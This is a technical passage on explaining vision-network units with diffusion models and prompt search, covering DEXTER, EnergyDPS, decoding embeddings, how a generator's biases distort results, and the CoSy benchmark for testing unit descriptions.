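In the image stage, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence in four denoising steps, and the vision network measures the activation. The gradient then flows back to the 768 numbers, but in early trials it was often too weak by that point to be useful. DEXTER therefore stores the word with the best average result so far for each gap, and adds a reward when BERT predicts that word.

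DEXTER depends heavily on this memory. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images from the final prompt for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many the classifier assigned to the right class. The share was 75% with the full method and 12% without the memory. So DEXTER works partly by trial and error over words, guided by the gradient.

In the same test, DEXTER's optimised prompts helped mainly in the 15 classes where human annotators had judged the classifier's main features to be context. In those classes, the prompts raised the figure from 43.1% with the class name alone to 63.0%. In the other 15, where the annotators had judged the main features to be part of the object, the class name worked about as well as DEXTER's prompt (86.4% against 87.9%). Descriptions written by ChatGPT did slightly worse than the class name in both groups.

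The most convincing evaluation used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER found eight words, none of which names a bird: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to sort the training photographs into groups and retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 90.5%. The same retraining with the true group labels reached 89.9%, and the best competing method reached 92.4%. This is much better evidence than another generated picture would have been, because the words led to a correct prediction about real photographs.

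DEXTER also writes reports, using a language model to caption 50 generated images and a second copy of the model to summarise the captions and state whether the class seems biased. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. The training data for one of them had too many men in the younger group. Crowd workers rated the reports about 4 out of 5, but they already knew which bias to look for. For the biased classifier, the report on the younger group listed skin tone and facial features before it mentioned a "slight focus" on men, so a reader who didn't know the bias might well have picked the wrong one.

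To check that the claims in the reports weren't made up, the team added visual cues from each report to a plain prompt. The average share of images assigned to the right class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. The share rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for 7 and fell for 3. For "puck", it rose from 0% to 79% when the prompt also mentioned an ice hockey game. The classifier may rely on the players and the ice, or Stable Diffusion may draw a recognisable hockey puck only when the prompt mentions hockey, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

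In another check, the search started with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final scores barely changed (76.8% against 75.4%), which shows that the starting word matters little. BERT and Stable Diffusion were the same in both conditions, so the check doesn't rule out an effect from their own biases.

### Guidance and prompts on the same features

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and with MACO, the method from the previous section that fixes an image's mix of frequencies. They chose 100 DINOv3 features at random and made four images per feature with each method. Raters who weren't told the method described what the four images had in common and scored how clear this was on a scale from 1 to 4.

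| Method | Mean activation | Human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The activations are similar because Zhou and colleagues tuned each method to match those of the top four ImageNet photographs, so the similarity is not a result of the comparison.

The study had four human raters, but the human averages in the table match the scores of only the first three. With all four, the averages are about 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS. EnergyDPS stays well ahead, but MACO moves above DiffExplainer. The raters also disagreed widely. One scored MACO and EnergyDPS almost equally, at 2.77 and 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57.

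A bigger problem is that the top rating goes to a very clear concept supported by "visually informative images", and a diffusion model trained on photographs produces clear, informative images for any unit. Nobody knew the right answer for any feature, and the study compared the raters' descriptions only with each other. If EnergyDPS had added the same irrelevant object to all four pictures, the score could have gone up.

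Another experiment in the paper indicates how much the generator can contribute. Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces. An automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but was still higher than for MACO (0.42) or DiffExplainer (0.33). A model trained only on faces can hardly be a better guide to 100 assorted features than those methods, so its higher score must reflect something else.

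The ratings do depend partly on the unit, though. In a small trial, GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for 100 features and 100 single neurons, all generated with the same diffusion model. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24. If the generator alone determined the ratings, the two averages should have been about equal.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish interpretability from realism. They call an image interpretable if it expresses the network's internal behaviour in a form that people can understand, whether or not it looks like a photograph. They use natural images because people can inspect them directly and because DINOv3 learned from them. For seismic data, where people can't read the raw measurements, they would use reconstructed maps of the ground instead. The distinction is sensible, but their rating study tests only whether people understand the images, not whether the images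 express the network's internal behaviour.

DEXTER did badly in the same setting. On one feature, its best activation was 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Real words describe classes well but seem to fit many internal features poorly.

### Decoding the network's own representation

Guidance and prompt search both start with a single unit, but another approach starts with everything a layer encodes about one photograph. The researcher passes the photograph through the vision network, keeps the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding, and has a diffusion model generate images from the embedding alone.

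*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) introduced a well-known model of this kind, unCLIP. Its decoder is a diffusion model that learned to invert CLIP's image encoder while CLIP stayed fixed. Because unCLIP was built to make pictures from text, it also has a part that turns a caption into a plausible image embedding. Studying CLIP requires only the decoder.

The fc6 generator also produced images from a layer's activity, but only one per code. A diffusion decoder produces a different image for each starting noise, and the method works by comparing these images. If the photograph shows a red car facing left, and the decoded images all show red cars, some facing left and some right, the natural interpretation is that the embedding contains the colour but not the direction.

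*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) used this approach on self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. In a common form of this training, the network receives two altered copies of a photograph, perhaps with different crops or colours, and learns to give them similar outputs. The decoded images suggested that the backbone, the main part of the network, which people keep and use, still responds to such alterations, although many people had concluded that the finished network ignores them. The projector, a few extra layers at the end that people usually discard after training, did seem to ignore them, along with many other changes.

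Comparing images decoded from the backbone and the projector is more convincing than looking at either set alone. Decoders of the same design, trained on the same photographs, should have much the same biases, so a large difference between their images probably comes from the embeddings.

When every image in a single set shares a feature, the generator may be the cause. Suppose an embedding encodes only the presence of a snorkel, and 98% of the snorkel photographs in the decoder's training data show water. A perfect decoder would then put water in 98% of its images. The chance that ten images all show water is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a researcher would probably conclude that the embedding encodes water. Embedding and decoding a photograph of a snorkel on a desk would be a better test. If the decoded images show a desk, the embedding encodes the background, and if they show water instead,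 the decoder added it.

Passing the decoded images back through the network supports the conclusion about things that vary between them, but not about things that stay constant. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* reports that its samples have representations faithful to the original, so the network gives nearly the same embedding to all the versions. The network might also give that embedding to a snorkel without water, but this check can't show whether it does because the decoder never draws one.

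An embedding also combines many units. To study one direction, a researcher can decode the embedding before and after adding that direction, using the same starting noise, and compare the two images.

### Costs and choosing a method

Zhou and colleagues measured the time and peak memory needed per sample on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. MACO took 48 seconds and about 7,800 MiB, EnergyDPS 96 seconds and about 14,600 MiB, and DiffExplainer 217 seconds and about 26,500 MiB. Searching all of ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, but the comparison is a little unfair because one pass through the photographs can record every feature at once.

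A prompt can also be reused to generate many images. DEXTER needs about ten minutes to find a prompt for a class, but can then produce 100 images and a report in about 15 seconds. EnergyDPS has to repeat the guided process for every image. A representation decoder takes the most work up front, since it requires training a diffusion model for each layer of interest, but after that it needs no search.

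The search can be done without running the generator. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) looked for images that activate chosen regions of the human brain. They trained a model to predict brain responses directly from an image embedding, changed the embedding until the predicted response was high, and only then used a diffusion model to generate the image. This takes less computation, but the finished image may not produce the response predicted from its embedding. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the finished images with a separate prediction model that was not used in the search, and its predicted responses generally rose as well. The check is easier with an artificial network, because the researcher can measure the unit's activation on the finished image.

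Guidance is usually the better choice for an internal feature that nobody can name, because it doesn't require describing the feature in words. Prompt search suits output classes, especially when the researcher wants a written guess to test or a large number of images. Decoding is best for finding out what a whole layer keeps or discards. If the unit may respond to something that rarely occurs in photographs, MACO or a Fourier search is worth running as well. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss such evidence, and a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs would be unlikely to draw the smiley emoji that caused images to be classified as bullfrogs.

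## How the generator's preferences enter the result

Whether an object appears in a generated picture depends on how often the generator draws it anyway and on how much the object raises the unit's activation. The formula in the first section combines these two factors, and an example with invented numbers shows how easy it is to mistake one for the other.

### What guided generation samples from

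Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the generator produces image *x* without guidance, and *s*(*x*) the unit's activation. At each denoising step, the diffusion model's noise estimate gives a direction in which to change the image, and this is the direction that raises log *p*(*x*) fastest. Guidance adds *β* times the gradient of the activation. Gradients add up, so the combined direction is

∇log *p*(*x*) + *β*∇*s*(*x*) = ∇log[ *p*(*x*) · exp(*β s*(*x*)) ]

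An unguided diffusion model would move the image in the same direction if it had learned from images with the distribution

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · exp(*β s*(*x*)) / *Z*

This tilted distribution contains the generator's ordinary images in different proportions. If one image activates the unit by 1 more than another, guidance multiplies its frequency relative to the other by exp(*β*). An image the generator never produces has *p*(*x*) = 0, so no amount of guidance will make it appear.

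The derivation is exact only for images without noise. Guidance works on noisy images, and adding noise to the tilted distribution gives a different result from tilting the noisy distribution. According to *What does guidance do?* (2024), several researchers had concluded from this that guided images don't follow *q*, and there is a proof for one simple case.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens instead with the kind of guidance that text-to-image models use to follow prompts more closely. In a simplified model that they could solve exactly, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish the prompted images and makes the images cluster around the one that the process would generate from zero noise. They found both effects in large image generators, though the clustering was limited.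 These results may not apply to activation guidance, which is a different procedure. If they do, and the central image contains grass, a real set of guided images could contain more grass than the formula predicts.

### Grass around a lawn mower

Suppose a unit's activation is 1 if the image contains a lawn mower and 0 otherwise, and *β* is 10. The generator draws mowers in 1% of its images. It puts grass in 90% of the images with a mower and in 20% of the others. Guidance multiplies the frequency of every mower image by exp(10), or about 22,000, and then rescales all the frequencies to add up to 100%.

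| Image | Share without guidance | Multiplied by | Share with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mower on grass | 0.9% | 22,026 | 89.6% |
| Mower without grass | 0.1% | 22,026 | 10.0% |
| Grass without a mower | 19.8% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Neither | 79.2% | 1 | 0.4% |

Grass appears in about 21% of the unguided images and about 90% of the guided ones. The increase comes entirely from the mowers, which the generator usually draws on grass. Someone comparing the two sets would conclude that the unit responds strongly to grass, even though grass has no effect on it.

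The right comparison is among mower images only. There, grass appears in 90% of the images both with and without guidance, so guidance has done nothing to it. (This comparison takes many more images, because only one unguided image in a hundred contains a mower. It also requires a correct guess that the mower is what matters.)

If a unit gains an extra 0.3 from grass, guidance multiplies the odds of grass among mower images by exp(10 × 0.3), or about 20. The odds rise from 9 to 1 without guidance to about 181 to 1, so the share of mower images with grass rises from 90% to 99%. The unit does prefer grass, but ten images would hardly reveal it, because all ten would show grass about 95% of the time for this unit but also about 35% of the time for the unit that doesn't respond to grass.

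A generator that puts grass in only 30% of its mower images would make the difference obvious. The table also includes a unit whose value falls by 0.1 when the image contains grass.

| Effect of grass on the unit | Grass in mower images, 90% generator | Grass in mower images, 30% generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% |
| Gains 0.3 | 99% | 90% |
| Loses 0.1 | 77% | 14% |

With the 30% generator, ten pictures would usually be enough to tell the two units apart. At least eight of the ten would contain grass about 92% of the time for the unit that responds to grass, and less than 0.2% of the time for the unit that doesn't.

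The table shows grass in 90% of the mower pictures for two different units, one that doesn't respond to grass and one that responds to it quite strongly, because the pictures come from different generators. With the generator that adds grass to 90% of mowers by itself, grass appears in three quarters of the pictures even for a unit that grass inhibits. One therefore can't infer much about a unit from the share of pictures with grass without knowing how often the generator adds grass to mowers by itself.

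### An argument from 2016

The lawn mower example comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who used it to explain why synthetic images are better evidence than photographs. If a photograph of a mower on grass activates a neuron, they wrote, nobody can tell whether the grass matters. But if an image synthesised to activate the lawn mower neuron contains grass, as theirs did, "we can be more confident" that the neuron has learned to respond to the grass.

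This is true, but with the 90% generator the gain in confidence is tiny. Suppose someone thinks grass is equally likely to add 0.3 to the activation or to add nothing. The probability that a mower picture contains grass is 99% in the first case and 90% in the second, so seeing one picture with grass raises their confidence that grass matters from 50% to about 52%. With the 30% generator, the same picture would raise it to about 75%.

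The argument is much stronger for a search over free pixels, because nothing in such a search favours grass over any other background. Nguyen and colleagues extended it to a generator trained on photographs, where it is much weaker.

The formula is only an idealisation of Nguyen and colleagues' method, which searches for a single code with a high activation rather than sampling from a tilted distribution. They also point out that their generator has no defined probability for each image. Still, if grass makes no difference to the activation, the search doesn't select against it, and whether grass appears depends on what the generator draws for codes that produce mowers.

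Their conclusion about the neuron may still be correct. *Stranger Things* (2026), a paper on objects that appear without their usual neighbours, describes reliance on such context as well documented for older recognition networks and less so for current ones. A classifier from 2016 could easily have learned to use grass, but we think so because of what is already known about such classifiers, and the picture adds little evidence.

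### What generators leave out

If a generator rarely produces something, guidance may be too weak to make it appear often. Suppose a unit responds only to bird feeders, and without guidance the generator produces one in every million images. With *β* at 10, bird feeders would appear in about 2% of the guided images. A real unit would probably also respond weakly to something more common, such as birds or garden fences, and the guided images would show that instead.

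Bird feeders are a real case. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took photographs with captions and had a text-to-image model draw a new image from each caption. They passed both sets through DINOv2, an earlier relative of the DINOv3 network, and compared the activations of 32,000 sparse autoencoder features. For each feature *k* they calculated

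*δ*(*k*) = *σ*(average activation on generated images − average activation on photographs)

where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Below 0.1, which corresponds to a drop in average activation of about 2.2, they called the concept suppressed, and above 0.9 they called it exaggerated.

Across Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, the suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank areas of documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. The captions came from real photographs, so odd prompts alone don't explain the gaps. These generators are old, and newer ones probably have different gaps.

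The measurement doesn't show whether a generator leaves out bird feeders or draws them in a way that DINOv2 doesn't recognise. This hardly matters when studying DINOv2, because the feature doesn't activate in either case. It matters when studying another network, which might recognise feeders that DINOv2 misses.

### What generators add

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, measured how often generators draw things nobody requested. They tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024, asking each for 100 different objects, three images per object. A captioning model described every image, and they compared the objects in the caption with those in the prompt:

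*H* = 1 − (objects in both) / (objects in either)

For example, if the prompt asks for an apple and the image shows an apple hanging from a tree, one of the two objects is in both lists and *H* is 0.5. An image of an apple tree with no apples would score 1. The average over all models was about 0.55. (Vice and colleagues describe this as an overlap of 55%, but by their own formula the overlap is 45%.)

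Omissions contribute very little to this for general-purpose models. A separate classifier failed to find the requested object in only 0.2% of their images, but their average *H* was 0.52. So for common objects, the usual problem is additions. *H* has improved somewhat, from 0.56 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.49 for the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The medium version, which Ferrando and colleagues used to test their explanations of features, scored 0.50.

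These scores are a rough guide, because a caption for an ordinary photograph of an apple would also mention a table or a tree. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the generator adds more than photographs contain. But even if it doesn't, a researcher testing whether an apple activates a unit still has the problem that the tree may be what activates it.

Even a generator built to separate objects that usually appear together can introduce or strengthen other pairings. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) describes DecoupleGen, a system that makes training images that separate familiar pairs of objects. In one example involving a cup and a dining table, the system drew a spoon with the cup, although neither the original image nor the prompt included one. In another, it successfully removed a person but kept the dining table, which strengthened a different pairing.

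Changing the prompt doesn't necessarily change what a generator adds to an image. *ContextBias* (2026) gave four newer generators (Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image) prompts about occupations, such as "farmer" and "baker", with and without a described setting. It compared the people, camera views, objects and scenes in the resulting images, and it lists biases that persisted across settings in at least two of the generators.

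Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, found that pairing an object with an attribute can amplify a generator's existing bias. A researcher who measures what a generator adds to "mower" and to "red" separately may therefore not know what it adds to "red mower".

### Traces that a network can detect

The fact that an image is generated can affect a unit's response, even if the image contains exactly the right objects. Many vision networks respond differently to generated images and photographs, including networks not trained to tell them apart.

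The evidence comes from research on detecting AI-generated images. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 24 collections of real and generated images. They report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated image higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%. A detector that takes a weighted sum of the outputs of DINOv3, with DINOv3 itself unchanged, had an average AUC of 94.0%.

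Xu and colleagues also made a detector without showing it any generated images. They took a network trained on images and text, used it to convert the phrases "an AI-generated image" and "a real image" into vectors, and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction in the network's output, so it can be treated as a unit like any other. For the PE-Core network, this unit reached an AUC of 95.7%, and generated images scored on average 2.1 standard deviations higher than real ones. For an older CLIP network, the AUC was 55.7%, close to guessing, and the gap was only 0.3 standard deviations.

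Other units can pick up part of this difference. Suppose a unit's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the "AI-generated" direction, and the network's activity varies equally in all directions. A gap of 2.1 standard deviations along the "AI-generated" direction shifts the unit by about 0.4 standard deviations, whatever the image shows. The sign of the cosine determines whether the shift is up or down. When Ferrando and colleagues compared generated pictures with random photographs, a shift like this could have helped some explanations and hurt others.

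Part of the apparent difference between real and generated images is file format, because most real images in the usual collections are JPEGs and most generated ones are PNGs. Xu and colleagues made four versions of each image, with different compression, and tested all 16 combinations. Most of the trained detectors' scores changed considerably when the real and generated images swapped formats. The DINOv3 detector still averaged 92.1%, and 88.6% in its worst combination, so format explains only a small part of its success. But format can matter a lot in a small experiment. When Xu and colleagues saved the same photographs in different sizes and formats, scores along another network's "AI-generated" direction typically moved by 0.9 standard deviations.

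*Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) supports the finding about PE. When a detector's weights started from the text embeddings for "AI generated" and "a real photo", its average on nine collections of web images rose from 84.8% to 92.9%.

*Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) reports signs that DINOv3 relies more on broad, low-frequency structure across the whole image than on local defects. If this is right, a little blurring would leave many of these traces in place.

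### When the generator and the network share features

Many text-to-image models use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt. If the network under study is also CLIP, the generator and the network may make the same errors. Suppose CLIP barely distinguishes a lawn mower from a leaf blower. The generator might draw something in between for "lawn mower", and CLIP might respond to it as a lawn mower. The test would pass but show little about how CLIP responds to photos of real mowers.

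Qin, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, found that CLIP places generated images closer to text in general than it places real images. They averaged CLIP's encodings of 1,000 strings of random letters, and generated images were more similar to this average than real images were. Generated images were also more similar to image descriptions. A CLIP score for how well a generated image matches a description is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, whatever the description.

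This result is compatible with the near-chance result for CLIP from Xu and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Qin and colleagues compared average similarity to text, using the output of layer 11 of CLIP's image encoder, where the gap was largest. Xu and colleagues tried to classify individual images using the difference between two phrases. Two groups can have different averages and still overlap almost completely. The gap also doesn't show that a shared text encoder is responsible, since generated images might be closer to text for other reasons, such as simpler compositions.

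The fc6 generator learned to reconstruct images from CaffeNet's own features, so some of the clarity of its CaffeNet pictures may come from the match between the two networks. A researcher who compared these pictures with the generator's poorer ones for other networks might wrongly conclude that CaffeNet had learned clearer concepts.

### What a prompt cannot express

Searching for a prompt adds another restriction. The search can only choose among the sets of images that some prompt produces, and the tilted distribution may not be one of them. Zhou and colleagues call this the prompt information bottleneck. Let *D*(*a*, *b*) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *a* from *b*, and let *q* be the tilted distribution with the required average activation. For the images *r* of any prompt that reaches at least the same average,

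*D*(*r*, *p*) − *D*(*q*, *p*) ≥ *D*(*r*, *q*)

The left side is how much further the prompt's images depart from the generator's ordinary output than they need to. The right side is how much they differ from the tilted distribution. So if no prompt produces exactly the tilted distribution, every prompt that activates the unit enough also changes the images in ways the activation doesn't require. For example, a search for a unit that responds to a certain curve might settle on "bridge". The images would then contain water, cables and roads, and the curve would be easy to overlook.

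The inequality doesn't determine how large the gap is for real units. DEXTER's low activation on a DINOv3 feature is consistent with a bottleneck, but the result comes from one feature and an unstable search. DiffExplainer's invented words did reach high activations, but Zhou and colleagues report that its pictures often had different subjects from the photographs that activated the same features most, while the pictures from EnergyDPS stayed closer. They judged this by eye, and they have a competing method.

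Xu and colleagues, who had no stake in this question, provide better evidence. They separated compressed from uncompressed photographs almost perfectly using a network's image embeddings. Directions made from the names of file formats hardly separated them, with AUCs between 0.40 and 0.51 for JPEG compression at three quality levels. The network clearly represents compression, but those names don't give a direction that detects it. Words worked as well as directions computed from the images for the subject of a picture and for its type, such as painting or photograph. Prompts should therefore work well for units that respond to nameable objects and badly for units that respond to, say, a particular kind of blur.

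### Same activation, different subject

How much can a picture change while the activation stays the same? Zhou and colleagues tested this by guiding a diffusion model with two scores at once. One was the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature in DINOv3. The other was a CLIP score for how well the image matched a long prompt describing a great white shark underwater. The target was

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(*β s*(*x*) + *η f*(*x*))

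where *f* is the CLIP score and *η* is its strength. In the four images they show, the activation was 16.8, 16.7, 17.7 and 16.1, while the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 10.1, 31.3 and 40.8. The pictures changed subject as the CLIP score rose, although the feature responded about equally to all of them.

Zhou and colleagues wanted to show that adding a second goal changes what the pictures explain. The experiment also bears on the choice of generator. The formula above is the same as

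*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*′(*x*) · exp(*β s*(*x*)), with *p*′(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(*η f*(*x*))

Guiding a neutral generator towards sharks has the same target as using a generator that already draws too many sharks. A researcher with the biased generator would add no second score. They would see an activation that looked right and pictures of sharks, and would have no reason to suspect that the generator's bias was acting as a second score.

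Four images for one feature and one prompt are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that very different pictures can strongly activate this feature.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reference image in place of the prompt, rewarding pictures that matched it pixel by pixel. The pictures grew more like the reference while the activation stayed roughly constant. Either the feature responds to something that takes up little of the picture, or part of the activation came from patterns a viewer wouldn't notice.

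### What a natural-image prior hides

The generator can add things the unit doesn't respond to. It can also remove things the unit does respond to, including unnoticed patterns of this kind, because they don't look like anything in a photograph.

The lawn mower unit might have an activation of 3 for a certain fine pattern of coloured dots, three times its activation for a mower. The generator learned from photographs, so it might produce that pattern with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. With *β* at 10, guidance multiplies this by exp(30), or about 10¹³, but the pattern still has practically no chance of appearing. The guided pictures would all show mowers, even though the pattern activates the unit most.

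Nguyen and colleagues regarded such patterns mainly as a nuisance. They used a generator to exclude what they called "fooling" images, which activate a neuron without resembling the natural images it has learned to detect. Excluding them makes sense for finding out which familiar objects activate the neuron, but less sense for finding out what the network uses.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that patterns that look meaningless to people can help a network classify images. They altered photographs very slightly so that a classifier assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class, so that the labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also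 occur in real photographs and help to predict the class. A generator trained to make images that look good to people may well fail to reproduce these patterns.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, started with noise and changed it until it produced nearly the same activity across a whole layer as a photograph did. They called the result a model metamer. People often couldn't recognise metamers made from late layers, although the network responded to them much as it did to the original photographs. Any unit that depends only on the matched layer must therefore give nearly the same activation to a photograph of a dog and to an image that looks like noise, but a search restricted to natural images would return only the photograph.

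A metamer shows which differences a layer ignores, not what a unit responds to most. Still, the metamer results mean that pictures from a generator can make a unit seem much closer to human perception than it is. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, which suggests that each network has its own blind spots, and a generator trained on photographs is unlikely to reveal them.

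## Testing a guess about a unit with images made from text

Searching for images that activate a unit usually ends in a guess, such as "this unit detects bird feeders". When researchers test the guess with generated images, the result depends heavily on which other images they use for comparison.

### From a guess to a score

The researcher writes the guess as a short phrase, puts it into a prompt and generates a set of concept images. A second set, the control images, should not show the concept. The network processes both sets, and a formula turns the unit's two lists of activations into a score.

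In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used this procedure to build a benchmark for comparing automatic methods that describe units in words. They generated 50 images for each description with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a text-to-image model from 2023. The controls were photographs from the validation set of the network's training dataset. If a unit produced a map of values, they averaged the map.

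They chose the prompt by using CLIP to measure how similar the generated images were to photographs of the same classes. For ImageNet, "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description scored highest, at 0.72, and "a painting of" scored lowest, at 0.64. For scenes, "photo of" scored highest.

CoSy uses two scores. Let *a* stand for the *n* control activations and *b* for the *m* concept activations. The first score is the AUC from the previous section, here the share of all pairs in which the concept image beats the control image:

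AUC = (number of pairs with *b* > *a*) / (*n* · *m*)

The second score is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

MAD = (mean of *b* − mean of *a*) / (standard deviation of *a*)

AUC depends only on how the activations rank, so one extreme activation can't distort it. But once every concept image activates the unit more strongly than every control image, AUC stays at 1 however large the gap becomes, while MAD keeps growing.

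Suppose a unit's activations are 2, 5, 6 and 7 for four concept images and 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 for five photographs. The activations of 5, 6 and 7 are each higher than those for all five photographs. The activation of 2 is higher only than the 1, because a tie doesn't count. The concept image therefore has the higher activation in 16 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.80. The means are 5 and 2.6, and the standard deviation for the photographs is 1.14, so the MAD is (5 − 2.6) / 1.14, or 2.1.

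Most definitions of AUC count a tie as half a win, but CoSy's formula gives ties no credit. This rarely matters for ordinary neurons, but a sparse autoencoder feature is exactly zero for most images. If a feature is zero on every control and active on half of the concept images, CoSy's formula gives 0.5, which looks like chance, while the usual definition gives 0.75. The MAD is undefined because it divides by the standard deviation of the controls, which is zero. Anyone who applies CoSy to these features should probably change both formulas.

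### Generated controls

Now suppose the researcher replaces the photographs with generated images of unrelated things, which produce activations of 3, 4, 4 and 5. The same concept images now win only 11 of 16 pairs. The AUC falls to 0.69 and the MAD to 1.2.

The average control has risen from 2.6 to 4, so 1.4 of the original 2.4 advantage comes from something that unrelated generated images also have. With photographs as controls, that 1.4 would be mistaken for evidence that the guess is right.

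The previous section estimated that the traces in generated images could shift a unit's activation by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the activations follow a normal distribution, this shift alone would give a completely wrong guess an AUC of 0.61. The prompt can cause a similar problem if it produces close-ups. A unit that responds to any large object in the middle of the picture will tend to respond more strongly to close-ups than to ordinary photographs, whatever the close-ups show.

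### Checks on output classes

Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on output units, whose correct labels are the names of their classes. They took 50 classes from each of four ImageNet classifiers. First, they compared the units' responses to generated images and photographs of the same class. The median activation was slightly higher for the generated images in all four networks, though the gap was less than one standard deviation. They then scored the true labels and randomly chosen ones.

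| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

Different random seeds for the generator hardly changed the result. Each of the six classes tested had an average AUC of at least 0.99 over ten seeds.

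The random labels also provide some evidence about traces. They compare unrelated generated images with photographs, and the average is close to 0.5, so generated images as such don't generally raise these units' activations. But an average over 50 units can hide shifts that go up for some units and down for others. Individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.23, so a random label only one standard deviation above the average scored about 0.7. (Some of these labels may simply have resembled the true class.)

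These results are reassuring for output units, but those are also the easiest units to test. Training pushes each one to respond to a single named class, and SDXL can generate good images of most ImageNet classes. The true labels raise the activation by 6 to 13 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.4 makes no practical difference.

Nobody knows the correct label for a hidden unit, and there may not be a good one. The effects are also smaller. In ViT-B/16, the best method's labels for hidden units had an average MAD of 1.67, so a shift of 0.4 would be about a quarter of that.

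### The benchmark on hidden units

Kopf and colleagues compared three description methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. MILAN writes free-form descriptions with a captioning network trained on people's descriptions of image regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose a word from a long list. INVERT chooses the label whose photographs the unit separates best from all others. The table gives the average AUC.

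| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by maximising AUC on photographs. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT in every network except ViT-B/16. Which of the two does better therefore depends on the score, but both do much better than MILAN on either score.

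Scores were generally lower in the earlier layers of ResNet18. Feature visualisations of units there show simple patterns, while the description methods mostly gave the names of more complex things.

MILAN's low scores are hard to interpret. It often produced descriptions such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing", which SDXL then had to turn into pictures. A close-up photo of "white areas" might show snow, a wall or something with hardly any white in it. If the unit doesn't respond, the score is low whether the description was wrong or SDXL failed to draw a correct one.

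Kopf and colleagues reply that when SDXL struggles to draw an abstract concept, the description is also partly at fault, since people should be able to understand an explanation. That is fair for "similar patterns", but anyone can understand "white areas", and a researcher could test that guess without a generator by selecting photographs that contain a lot of white. MILAN's averages therefore include both wrong descriptions and an unknown number of correct ones that SDXL couldn't draw.

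### Near-miss concepts as controls

Generated images of unrelated things are too easy as controls when a guess is almost right. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) give the example of a unit that detects golden retrievers but is wrongly guessed to detect "pembroke", another breed of dog. If the controls show only animals other than dogs, both "golden retriever" and "pembroke" will probably score well. They therefore use images of similar concepts as controls, which for "golden retriever" means other dog breeds.

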